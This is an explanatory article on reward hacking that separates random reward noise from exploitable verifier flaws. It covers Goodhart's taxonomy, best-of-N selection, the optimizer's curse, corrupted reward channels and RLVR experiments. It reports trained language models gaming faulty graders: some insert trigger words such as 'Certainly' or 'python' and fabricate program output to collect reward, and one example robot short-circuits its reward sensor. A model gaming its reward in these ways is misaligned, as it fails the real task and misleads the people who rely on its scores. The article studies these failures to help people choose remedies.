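# Gaming or noise? How the kind of reward error decides which remedy works

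## What counts as noise and what counts as gaming

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system that learns from a score raises the score while the work it stands for does not improve, or gets worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect stand-in for the real goal leads to poor performance on the real goal. The definition leaves open why the stand-in is imperfect, and the reason matters a great deal to anyone trying to fix the problem.

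Suppose a model writes 100 computer programs, half of them correct, and two faulty graders mark them. The first grader reverses the marks of ten programs chosen at random. The second marks correctly except that it passes any program with the word "please" in a comment, and ten of the wrong programs happen to have it. Each grader therefore makes ten mistakes. If the model is then trained on the marks, nothing it learns can affect which marks the first grader reverses. But it can get more passes from the second grader by writing "please" more often, and once every program contains the word, every program passes. If half the programs are still wrong, the second grader's error rate has risen from 10% to 50% without any change to the grader itself.

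Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, ran roughly this comparison on arithmetic problems with a small language model. After training with a perfect grader, the model got 85.6% of test problems right. It got 84.0% after training with a grader that passed 20% of wrong answers at random, and 0.6% after training with one that passed any answer containing the word "python".

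### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for producing outputs. The true objective is what the designers want from the policy, whether or not they can measure it. Usually they can't measure it, or can't do so the millions of times that training requires, so they train on a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the true objective.

The proxy reward for a language model usually comes from either a reward model or a verifier. A reward model is a second neural network that developers train on human judgements to score outputs. A verifier is an automatic check that accepts or rejects an output, such as a test suite for programs, an answer matcher for mathematics, or sometimes another language model acting as judge. Training on a verifier's verdicts is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

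In a typical round of RLVR, the policy writes several answers to the same problem, and the verifier gives each answer a 1 or a 0. The training algorithm compares each score with the group's average, without using the true objective, then makes the above-average answers a little more likely in future and the below-average ones a little less. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, their survey of 58 studies of verifier error, that the most common algorithm of this type amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes.

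A wrong output that the verifier accepts is a false positive, and a correct output that it rejects is a false negative. Both are easy to find. Gupta and Joshi mention string matchers that treat "0.5" as a different answer from "1/2" and language-model judges that approve a response consisting of a single colon.

### Garrabrant's four failures

An older vocabulary for this comes from economics. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces Goodhart's law from a remark Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975 through later rewordings by Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern. The popular form of the law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

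Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that Goodhart's law covers at least four different mechanisms. Garrabrant illustrated each with a basketball example and suggested how to address it.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Basketball example | Garrabrant's remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for lucky measurement error | A random seven-footer probably plays worse than the best player, who is 6'3" | Choose the highest score anyway; look for a proxy that tracks the goal more tightly |
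| Causal | Proxy and goal go together, but pushing up the proxy does not push up the goal | Someone practises basketball in order to grow taller | Choose among existing options by score instead of intervening on the score, or work out the causal structure first |
| Extremal | The relationship between proxy and goal breaks down at extreme scores | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk | Quantilization and regularization: go for a high score, but not one so high that it leaves familiar territory |
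| Adversarial | Another agent, with a goal of its own, exploits the proxy | Aspiring players lie about their height | Very hard; keeping the proxy secret may work on ordinary adversaries |

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, turned these sketches into small formal models. In the regressional model, the metric M equals the goal G plus normally distributed noise. When M is high, both G and the noise tend to be high, so G tends to be lower than M. They consider this the only unavoidable effect, since it occurs with every inexact metric.

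They divide extremal failure into two kinds. In the first, people fit a simple curve to ordinary cases, and the terms they left out dominate at extreme values. In the second, the relationship between the metric and what it measures changes, as when a wind gauge reads low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design tolerance. Their version of causal failure includes a teacher altering grades, which raises the metric without anyone learning anything.

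When the error is purely regressional, Garrabrant's advice is to keep picking the option with the highest score. That option will probably turn out worse than its score, but it is still the best choice. This differs from the common rule of thumb that a noisy reward calls for conservatism, meaning some limit on how hard the system optimises. Garrabrant lists two such limits, but as remedies for extremal failure. Quantilization picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of ordinary outputs. Regularization, for language models, mostly means a KL penalty for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a reference model.

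Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reached the same conclusion for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If independent, normally distributed noise were the only fault, the true reward would keep rising as the proxy rose. In their experiments, which used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, the true reward rose and then fell. They attributed most of the fall to extremal failure, in which optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on.

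MIRI's *Robust Delegation*, an essay by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, adds a refinement for the regressional case, pulling each score towards typical values in proportion to how noisy it is (a Bayes estimate). This usually removes the disappointment without changing the choice, but occasionally it improves the choice too. In their example of such an improvement, a quantity has a variance of 1 and its measurement is always off by exactly 10, up or down with even odds. One can almost always tell from the size of the reading which error occurred, and subtract it.

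Picking the highest score can fail when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are uncommon but not negligible. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) models the proxy as the true value plus an independent error. If very large errors are vanishingly rare, as under a normal distribution, one can optimise as hard as one likes. But if the error has a heavy tail, and one sufficiently heavier than the true value's, hard selection selects almost purely for error, and the result is no better than with no selection at all.

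Several commenters on that post doubted the independence assumption. One pointed out that a proposal full of skilful manipulation does not mislead its judge the way random noise would. That seems right, but it supports treating such cases as extremal or worse, not the rule of thumb. Conservatism suits a proxy that fails on unfamiliar outputs or has occasional huge errors. On this analysis, optimising less in response to ordinary noise mostly yields less of the true objective.

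### Two meanings of "adversarial"

In the original scheme, an adversarial failure requires a second party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant give two main versions. In one, which they connect with Campbell's law, the agent knows which metric the regulator will use and arranges for high values of that metric to serve its own aims too. The other is the cobra effect, named after the (possibly apocryphal) story of a British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. The breeders already wanted money, and the bounty gave them a way to get it.

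A policy need not have had a goal before training. In Manheim and Garrabrant's cobra model, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's metric. If the old goal is zero, the agent only optimises the metric. It can still end up exploiting every flaw in the metric, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

This is how the word "adversarial" came to cover policies too. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described a learning system as adversarial toward its reward function, because to the agent a flaw in the reward is just part of how the environment works. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, attributed some reward gaming to reward models' vulnerability to adversarial inputs, the odd-looking examples that a neural network misjudges. They distinguished reward gaming from reward tampering,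 in which the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. Demski and Garrabrant connect the two senses of "adversarial" by pointing out that a search through a rich enough space will inevitably find some candidates that implement adversarial strategies, even if nobody put an adversary there.

Researchers have not settled where gaming belongs. Gao and colleagues redefine adversarial failure as the policy actively manipulating the proxy, and thought their own models were too weak to do this. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define specification gaming as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses its point. Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, classify it as extremal failure. Their example is an agent in a boat race that goes in circles hitting the same reward blocks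 and never follows the track. They classify tampering as causal failure. They could not find a fixed place for adversarial failure, because an adversary can exploit any gap between proxy and goal.

Most of what people now call gaming would not have counted as adversarial in 2018, but this matters less than it might seem for choosing a remedy. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes a consensus in research on proxies that the gap between a proxy and the true goal is a property of the proxy, not of the optimiser's intent. The "python" grader fits that description well enough. Gaming therefore means the learned, repeated production of outputs that earn reward through a flaw in the proxy, whether or not there is any intent to exploit it.

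### Are the categories too broad?

A forum reply, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects to both ends of the scheme. It argues that "regressional" Goodhart isn't Goodhart's law at all. Taller people are on average better at basketball, and if that trend holds all the way up, then height was an imperfect measure before anyone selected on it and is no worse afterwards. The reply finds it unsurprising that people who cannot measure something perfectly also fail to optimise it perfectly.

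This is a fair point about what Goodhart meant, but the category is still useful. Regressional error is the only one of the four cases in which the right response is to keep choosing the top score, and someone who can't tell it from the others will give up true reward without gaining anything.

The objection to the "adversarial" category is more serious. The reply's author eventually decided to keep the category but still found it extremely broad and wanted to subdivide it. Manheim agreed in response that adversarial failure was the least clear of the four types. A later paper by Manheim argues that every multi-agent failure is one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

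The loose sense of "adversarial" covers both executives who inflate earnings to collect a bonus and a policy that has happened upon a word that raises its reward. Keeping the metric secret might restrain the executives, but it should do very little about the policy, because trial and error can lead to that word without any knowledge of the metric.

### Three kinds of error

Garrabrant's scheme sorts failures by how optimisation goes wrong. Someone with a faulty grader will find it more useful to sort the grader's errors by whether the policy can exploit them.

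Noise is error that does not depend on anything the policy can control. Under Egashira and colleagues' strict definition, the chance of a wrong mark can depend on whether the answer is correct, but not on the question or anything else about the answer. The false positive and false negative rates therefore stay constant as the policy changes during training.

Systematic error depends on some property of the task or the output, so it recurs whenever that property does. By Gupta and Joshi's test, a systematic false positive is exploitable when the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The keyword graders' false positives are a clear example.

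Some errors are systematic, but the policy cannot exploit them. This category is often forgotten and is easy to mistake for noise. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied a widely used set of short programming tasks with about three tests each. With so few tests, some wrong programs pass, and the same ones pass every time, so the errors do not average out as noise does. Yet when Zhang trained three small models against these tests for 400 steps, the share of reward going to wrong programs did not grow in any of them, and in one it fell. The untrained models had already been making the same mistakes. One plausible reason the share did not grow is that each weak test suite misses different mistakes, so no single habit earned undeserved reward across tasks. Zhang claims nothing beyond that scale and length of training. Similarly, "cannot exploit" here means only that the policies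 people have tried did not exploit the errors.

False negatives mostly count as noise too, since a policy has nothing to gain from triggering them. But it can learn to avoid them, sometimes in unintended ways. When Egashira and colleagues had a grader reject every correct answer written in English, one of their models learned to do its arithmetic in Chinese.

The line between exploitable and unexploitable error is not sharp. Egashira and colleagues also tried a grader that passed any answer within a certain length range. Policies had difficulty targeting this range, and the share of wrong answers that passed mostly stayed below 30%. The share rose to around 50% when the range was wide, and it was also higher when the range was near 300, about the length the policy's answers tended towards anyway.

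Whether an error can be exploited depends on the policy and its stage of training, not just on the grader. The "python" grader that ruined the small base model did no harm to a similar model that had already learned to follow instructions, because that model never wrote "python" during training and so was never rewarded for it. When the researchers made the trigger work only half the time, the base models stopped exploiting it too. An error can also move from one category to another when the policy is stronger. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, working without an answer key, that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones.

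## Why averaging removes noise but leaves an exploit

In best-of-N selection, a policy might write 100 answers to a question, a scorer marks each, and a developer keeps the highest-scoring answer. This involves no training, so it isolates the effect of selection on each kind of error.

Let each score be U = V + X, where V is the answer's true value, X is noise, and the two are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The highest of 100 such draws averages about 2.51. The variances of V and X add up, so scores have a variance of 2, and the highest of 100 scores averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. V and X contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average the winner's true value is half of that, about 1.77, and the other half is noise. Gao and colleagues give the general rule that selection pressure divides between true value and noise in proportion to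 their variances.

A true value of 1.77 is better than it looks next to a score of 3.55. A random answer is worth 0 on average, and even a perfect scorer would only get the developer to 2.51.

Averaging closes much of that gap. If four scorers make independent errors, their average has a noise variance of 1/4. The winning score falls to about 2.80, but 80% of it is now true value, so the winner is worth about 2.24.

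Now suppose 1% of the policy's outputs contain an exploit, a feature that makes every scorer give a 10 to an answer worth −1. Ordinary answers almost never score 10, so the highest score goes to an exploit whenever the batch contains one, which happens 1 − 0.99^100 = 63% of the time. The expected true value of the top-scoring answer is 0.63 × (−1) + 0.37 × 1.77, or about 0.02, which is roughly what we would get by picking an answer without scoring.

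Averaging four scorers that share the flaw helps only in the 37% of batches without an exploit, and raises the expected true value to 0.19. An unlimited number of such scorers would raise it only to 0.28. Removing the flaw and keeping a single noisy scorer restores it to 1.77.

The table gives the expected true value of the chosen answer for different batch sizes.

| Answers per batch | Noise only, one scorer | Noise only, four scorers | With exploit, one scorer | With exploit, four scorers |
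| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.38 | 0.89 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.90 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

When noise is the only error, a larger batch always helps, but the gains shrink as the batch grows. The highest of N standard normal draws is on average at most √(2 log N), a classical bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse best-of-N. When the exploit is present and there is only one scorer, the true value peaks at around 15 answers per batch and then falls.

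A small test can miss this. With batches of 10, the exploit causes a loss of only 0.2, and someone who reads 50 random outputs has a 61% chance of seeing no exploit. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version. If two scorers differ only in how they treat the top fraction δ of outputs, the expected values of the winners they pick from batches of N differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N times the range of possible values. A flaw in the top 1% therefore stays nearly invisible until N is near 100.

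### The optimizer's curse

The gap between the winner's score and its true value long predates reward models. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. The analyst should expect that option to be worth less than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

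In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, reproduced in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019), three options are all worth exactly 0 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. That average rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ, but it shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an average disappointment of 0.54 for three options spaced one standard deviation apart, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. The analyst in that case picks the best option 73% of the time.

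The winner's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and the winner's true value is no higher than the best option's true value. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's. Because the estimates are unbiased, the best option's overestimate averages zero, so the winner's averages zero or more.

A post on a statistics blog, *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), points out that the curse lies in the forecast, not in the decision.

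The standard correction for the forecast is shrinkage, the Bayes estimate that Demski and Garrabrant describe. Suppose the true values of the options have mean m and variance τ², and the noise has variance σ². If both are normal, the best guess at the true value behind a score U is

E[V | U] = m + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) × (U − m).

In the worked example the fraction is 1/2, which turns the winning score of 3.55 into 1.77. With four scorers the fraction is 0.8. Every score is multiplied by the same fraction, so the choice stays the same.

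*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested this on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of test items. With 16 items, the winner's real advantage over the average rewrite was only 1% to 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the setting. The average measured advantage was 5 percentage points off the average on separate test items, and shrinking the measured advantages brought it within 0.6 points.

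But better forecasts did not lead to better instructions. Hu and Tang also tried several stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, including one based on shrinkage, and none beat the simple keep-if-better rule over whole runs. More test items did reduce the overstatement. The final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

Correlated errors can help or hurt, depending on what they correlate across. An error that affects all the options equally cannot change which one wins, so Smith and Winkler expected positive correlation between the estimates for different options to reduce the disappointment. In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) studied 448 selection pipelines and found that scoring every candidate on the same test items overstates the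 winner markedly less than giving each candidate its own items.

Averaging several scorers removes less noise when their errors on the same answer are correlated. If each pair's errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four scorers reduces the noise variance to 0.625 of a single scorer's, compared with 0.25 if the errors were independent, and no number of scorers gets it below 0.5. Averaging helps even less against a shared exploit, because the scorers all make the same error on the answers that score highest.

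Viakhirev and colleagues also show that noise can inflate a forecast only by a limited amount. For four options with independent, unbiased errors of variance 1, the overstatement cannot exceed about 1.22, whatever the shape of their distributions. The bound does not apply to an exploit, because its error is +11 every time instead of averaging zero.

### When caution changes the choice

Shrinkage does change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose true values have mean 0 and variance 1. A score of 3 with a noise variance of 4 shrinks to 3 × 1/5 = 0.6, while a score of 2 with a noise variance of 0.25 shrinks to 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6, so the option with the lower score has the higher expected true value.

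Selection makes this worse because the noisiest options are the most likely to produce a very high score. Suppose 50 of 100 answers have a noise variance of 4 and the other 50 have a variance of 0.25. Picking the highest raw score almost always selects one of the noisy answers, with a true value of about 1.0. Picking the highest shrunken score selects an answer with a true value of about 2.0.

If bad answers have the noisiest scores, best-of-N can do worse than picking at random, even when the noise is normally distributed. Gui and colleagues prove that, as the batch grows, the expected value of the selected answer approaches that of the answers with the largest noise variance. An answer needs an extremely lucky error to get an extreme score, and those errors occur mostly among the answers that are hardest to score. In their simulations where noise was larger for worse answers, true value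 fell as the batch grew in four of six settings. One failing scorer still had a ranking accuracy of 0.83, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the problem.

The errors average zero for every answer, but they aren't purely noise, because a policy that can make its answers harder to score can raise its chance of a lucky high mark. The usual remedies for noise still work. Averaging more scorers reduces the variance for every answer, and shrinkage handles the variance that remains.

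Caution also matters when the system can keep the current instruction instead of adopting the winner. Hu and Tang found that after the first round most rewrites made the instruction worse. In their model, if a typical change has a true effect of m (negative here), the system should accept a change only when its measured gain exceeds −m × σ²/τ². For a typical loss of 1 point and equal variances, the threshold is a measured gain of 1 point. This kind of rule did not help over whole runs. The reason may be that the current instruction had won earlier rounds partly by luck, so its inflated score already made it harder to replace. Hu and Tang suggest this mechanism but did not isolate it.

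None of this catches the exploit. With one scorer, shrinkage lowers its score from 10 to 5, still far above anything an ordinary answer gets. With four scorers, shrinkage lowers it only to 8, because the average is treated as more reliable. The estimate is then even further from the answer's true quality.

Knowing that the exploit exists would help. Under the normal model, an ordinary answer scores 10 or more about once in a trillion times, so a developer who knows that 1% of outputs are exploits that score 10 can conclude that any answer with a 10 is an exploit and throw it out. An exploit that scored 4 would be harder to identify, because about a fifth of batches of 100 contain an ordinary answer that scores higher than 4, but it would still win about half of all batches.

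### Pass-or-fail rewards

The same contrast appears when a verifier only accepts or rejects. A correct output earns an average reward of 1 minus the false negative rate, and a wrong output earns an average equal to the false positive rate. The gap between them is

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate.

A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier that passes 20% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of correct ones has J = 0.7. Because the training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, only the gap between the pass rates for correct and wrong outputs affects what the policy learns, and random errors scale the learning signal by J. Gupta and Joshi note that this scaling is exact when the algorithm only subtracts the average. The most common algorithm also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which adds another factor.

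Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies over a whole training run. Let p be the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer to a problem, σ the standard deviation of the rewards, and η the learning rate. In the simplest version of their model,

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)².

Everything on the right except J is positive (unless p is already 0 or 1), so the direction of change depends only on the sign of J. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is 0, there is no systematic change, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. By their estimate, training with a verifier at J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps to reach the same place as training with a perfect one. They summarise this as noise changing how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. The policy still has to produce a correct answer occasionally, or training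 has nothing to reinforce. With a limited training budget, slower learning can still mean a worse final model.

Best-of-N tolerates random reward errors less well than training does, because the policy stays the same. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that false negatives only slow the search, and a larger batch fully makes up for them. Random false positives limit the share of accepted answers that are correct, however many answers the policy generates. If one answer in ten is correct and the verifier passes all of those plus 20% of the wrong ones, only about 36% of accepted answers are correct. Training can get past this limit because each round makes correct answers more common.

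Averaging works here too, in the form of a majority vote. If three independent checks each have the error rates above, the majority passes 10.4% of wrong outputs and rejects 2.8% of correct ones, which raises J from 0.70 to 0.87.

All of this assumes that errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the output is correct. An exploit breaks that assumption. For example, a verifier might err only by passing wrong answers that contain a keyword, like the grader that passed any program containing "please". Suppose the policy solves half its problems when it makes an honest attempt, and 1% of its outputs are wrong answers with the keyword. The false positive rate is about 2%, so J is 0.98, and the formula predicts almost perfect learning. But an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.5, while an output with the keyword earns 1.

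Training therefore favours the keyword. If the policy ends up using it every time, J falls to 0 and no signal remains to move the policy away from the keyword. A majority vote among copies of this verifier would change nothing, because they all pass the same outputs.

J is an average over the policy's current outputs. Rad and colleagues allow error rates to drift during training, and say their equation then describes only the direction at each moment. But a single J still does not distinguish between wrong answers, and with an exploit some wrong answers receive far more reward than others.

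### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives a general model of the problem. An agent moves between states, each of which has a true reward. The agent sees only an observed reward, which a corruption function may have altered in a way that depends on the state. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

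With no limits on the corruption, an agent cannot learn which states are good. For every possible world there is another in which good and bad states are swapped and the corruption function exactly hides the difference. The agent observes the same thing in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that no agent's worst-case loss can be less than half that of the worst possible agent.

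In a much easier version of the problem, at most a few states are corrupt, most states have a decent true reward, and the agent can go anywhere and stay there. Even so, two corrupt states can be enough for a near-total loss. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the agent can lose 0.99 per step out of a possible 1.

This holds for an agent that maximises the observed reward, and even for one that knows rewards may be corrupt, treats them only as evidence, and tries to maximise the true reward. After visiting every state, the second agent settles on a favourite. But it would have made the same observations in a world where that favourite is nearly worthless and a state with a very low reading is the best. Only two readings need to be wrong for this, and revisiting those states gives the same readings again.

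Although this is a worst-case result, an agent that looks for high readings will tend to find states whose readings are too high. Everitt and colleagues point out that in their examples the agent prefers the corrupt states, which would be very unlikely if corruption were random.

To correct a false reward reading, the agent needs information from another source. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it cannot check the reading. Everitt and colleagues consider "decoupled" feedback, in which the agent can learn about a state's reward from other states. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can work out every true reward as long as it can observe each state either from one state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, the corrupt observations are always a minority, so a majority vote gives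 the right answer.

So averaging can defeat an exploit if most of the scorers don't share the flaw behind it. In the worked example, suppose only one of the four scorers has the flaw. The exploit's average score is (10 − 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = 1.75, below the 2.80 that the best ordinary answer typically gets, so the exploit seldom wins. If two of the scorers have the flaw, the average is 4.5 and the exploit wins again.

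Everitt and colleagues thought that occasional careful human evaluation could realistically meet their condition if it took place where the designers were confident nothing would interfere with it. Their guarantee assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the information, as with a faulty sensor. It does not cover a judge who is wrong about certain outputs no matter where the judging takes place. A keyword that fools every available judge causes this kind of error, and adding more of those judges provides no new information.

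A source that does not share the flaw may need to check only a few answers. In the worked example, a developer could have such a source check the highest-scoring answer, discard it if it is an exploit, and repeat with the next highest. A batch of 100 contains one exploit on average, so this takes about two checks per batch and brings the expected true value back to 1.77.

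## What happens when models train on each kind of error

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction that random errors merely slow learning if J, the pass rate for correct outputs minus the pass rate for wrong ones, is above 0. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 10,000 Python problems. They checked each program with a test suite, then flipped some of the results at random. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of held-out problems.

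| J | Wrong programs passed | Correct programs rejected | Held-out accuracy after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Accuracy rose when J was positive, barely changed when it was 0, and fell almost to zero when it was slightly negative. Part of that fall may have another cause, since Rad and colleagues point out that a failing model may write answers so long that the software cuts them off and scores them as zero.

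The experiment did not fully test whether noise only slows learning. Every noisy run was still behind the clean one when training stopped after 1,410 steps, and the researchers leave open whether they would have caught up with more training.

The two runs with J = 0.3 differ, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Their equation suggests that this depends on how good the policy is, because it divides J by the standard deviation of the rewards. At the start, 87% of programs are wrong. A verifier that makes only false negatives then passes about 4% of programs, which gives a standard deviation of 0.19, while one that makes only false positives passes about 74%, which gives 0.44. Learning should therefore be more than twice as fast with the false negatives at the start, but faster with the false positives once the policy gets more than half its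 answers right.

### How much random noise a policy tolerates

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped every reward for a randomly chosen share of mathematics questions. Gupta and Joshi report that with rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. With rewards flipped for half the questions, J is 0, and the model did not learn.

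Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, collapsed with only 30% of the questions flipped. J was 0.4 in that run, so the equation predicts only slower learning.

Flipping every mark for a problem is a fairly mild kind of noise. The training algorithm compares answers to the same problem, so the flip exactly reverses what the policy learns from that problem. If this happens to a fraction p of problems, the average learning signal is (1 − 2p) times the correct one. Flipping individual marks instead scrambles the comparisons within each problem.

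*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compares the two kinds of noise on the short programming tasks that Zhang used. With whole problems flipped, Qwen3 8B's average test score stayed within 1 point of the clean run's 89.0% at noise rates up to 20%. It was 2 points lower at 30% noise, and much lower at 40% and above. Flipping 10% of individual marks lowered the best score by 3 to 5 points across two models, so it did at least as much damage as flipping 30% of whole problems.

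These figures are not precise enough to set a safe level of noise, and Plesner and colleagues do not propose one. They had only 90 held-out problems. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and most comparisons between kinds of noise rest on one or two training runs. The researchers also never flipped the penalty for failing to produce a code block, so the model kept one reliable signal throughout.

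El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, found much larger losses from randomly flipping individual marks. (GRPO is the most common RLVR algorithm.) On competition mathematics, they marked 30% of wrong answers as correct and 40% of correct answers as wrong. At the same J of 0.3, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points and Qwen3-4B lost 27.4. The largest loss was 30.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B on grade-school problems with J at 0.1. Small differences probably mean little, since Llama-3.2-3B lost more under light noise than under heavy noise.

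The training setup may explain some of the disagreement. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, so a slower learner had no chance to catch up. They also used a KL penalty. Training then settles where the penalty's pull towards the reference model balances the reward, at

final odds of a correct answer = reference model's odds × exp(J / (βσ)),

where β is the strength of the penalty and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards at that point. Suppose the reference model is right 20% of the time and β is 1. The policy ends at 68% with a perfect verifier, but at 41% with one that makes 25% errors in each direction, and further training does not close the gap. If β is 0.1, both end at nearly 100%. A strong KL penalty can therefore turn a delay into a permanent loss, while a weak one hardly matters.

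They also left out clipping, a standard cap on how much one update can change the probability of an output. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring it in a short test raised the noisy results by about 6 points. That gain would still leave most of the largest losses unexplained.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues compared random flips with errors that a policy can learn to trigger. Their task was adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can mark this task perfectly, so they could train on faulty marks while tracking true accuracy.

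The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps. At each step, the model wrote four answers to each of 64 new problems. They chose a problem difficulty at which both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect verifier.

Training with reward errors can fall short of a clean run, one without those errors, in three ways. In a delay, true accuracy lags behind the clean run but ends up at a similar level. In a plateau, it rises but levels off below the clean run. In a collapse, it eventually falls, usually to almost nothing.

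| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | OLMo3-7B accuracy | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Clean run |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
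| Passes answers containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Passes answers containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Calling some of these results a "delay" understates them. After 500 steps of training with half its correct answers rejected, OLMo was still 13.5 points behind the clean run, which is a real loss for anyone who can't train longer.

The plateaus occurred because nearly every answer came to earn the same reward, which left the algorithm with almost no differences in reward to learn from. When the verifier passed near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50.

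The two keywords had such different effects because each came with a different behaviour. Models trained on "Certainly" put the word at the start of an answer and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Models trained on "python" wrote something that looked like a Python program and then made up its output.

This difference also shows up when Qwen gets 16 attempts at each problem. After training on "Certainly", it solved 90.0% of problems at least once, close to the clean run's 91.0%. It could still find the right answers but gave them less reliably. After training on "python", it solved only 4.0%, down from 86.2% before any training.

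The initial error rate did not predict the outcome well. In one test, the researchers changed the verifier that passed near misses so that it passed only those above the right answer, or only those below it. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the policies trained with it ended up worse, especially OLMo, probably because one-sided errors push a policy to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate.

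The pattern held across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. It changed somewhat for a small Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions. Accepting near misses as correct made this model collapse at every tolerance except the tightest, 0.01%, where it plateaued. The model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them put little pressure on it to improve.

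### Predicting which triggers do damage

Egashira and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on two properties of a trigger, both measurable before training. One is how often the trigger appears in the untrained model's answers. The other is its conditional advantage, which measures whether answers containing the trigger tend to be better or worse than the model's other answers.

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average for its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. To find the conditional advantage of a trigger t, the researchers compute advantages from a perfect verifier's marks and average them over S, the set of answers that contain t:

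C(t) = (1/|S|) × Σ A*(y), summed over the answers y in S.

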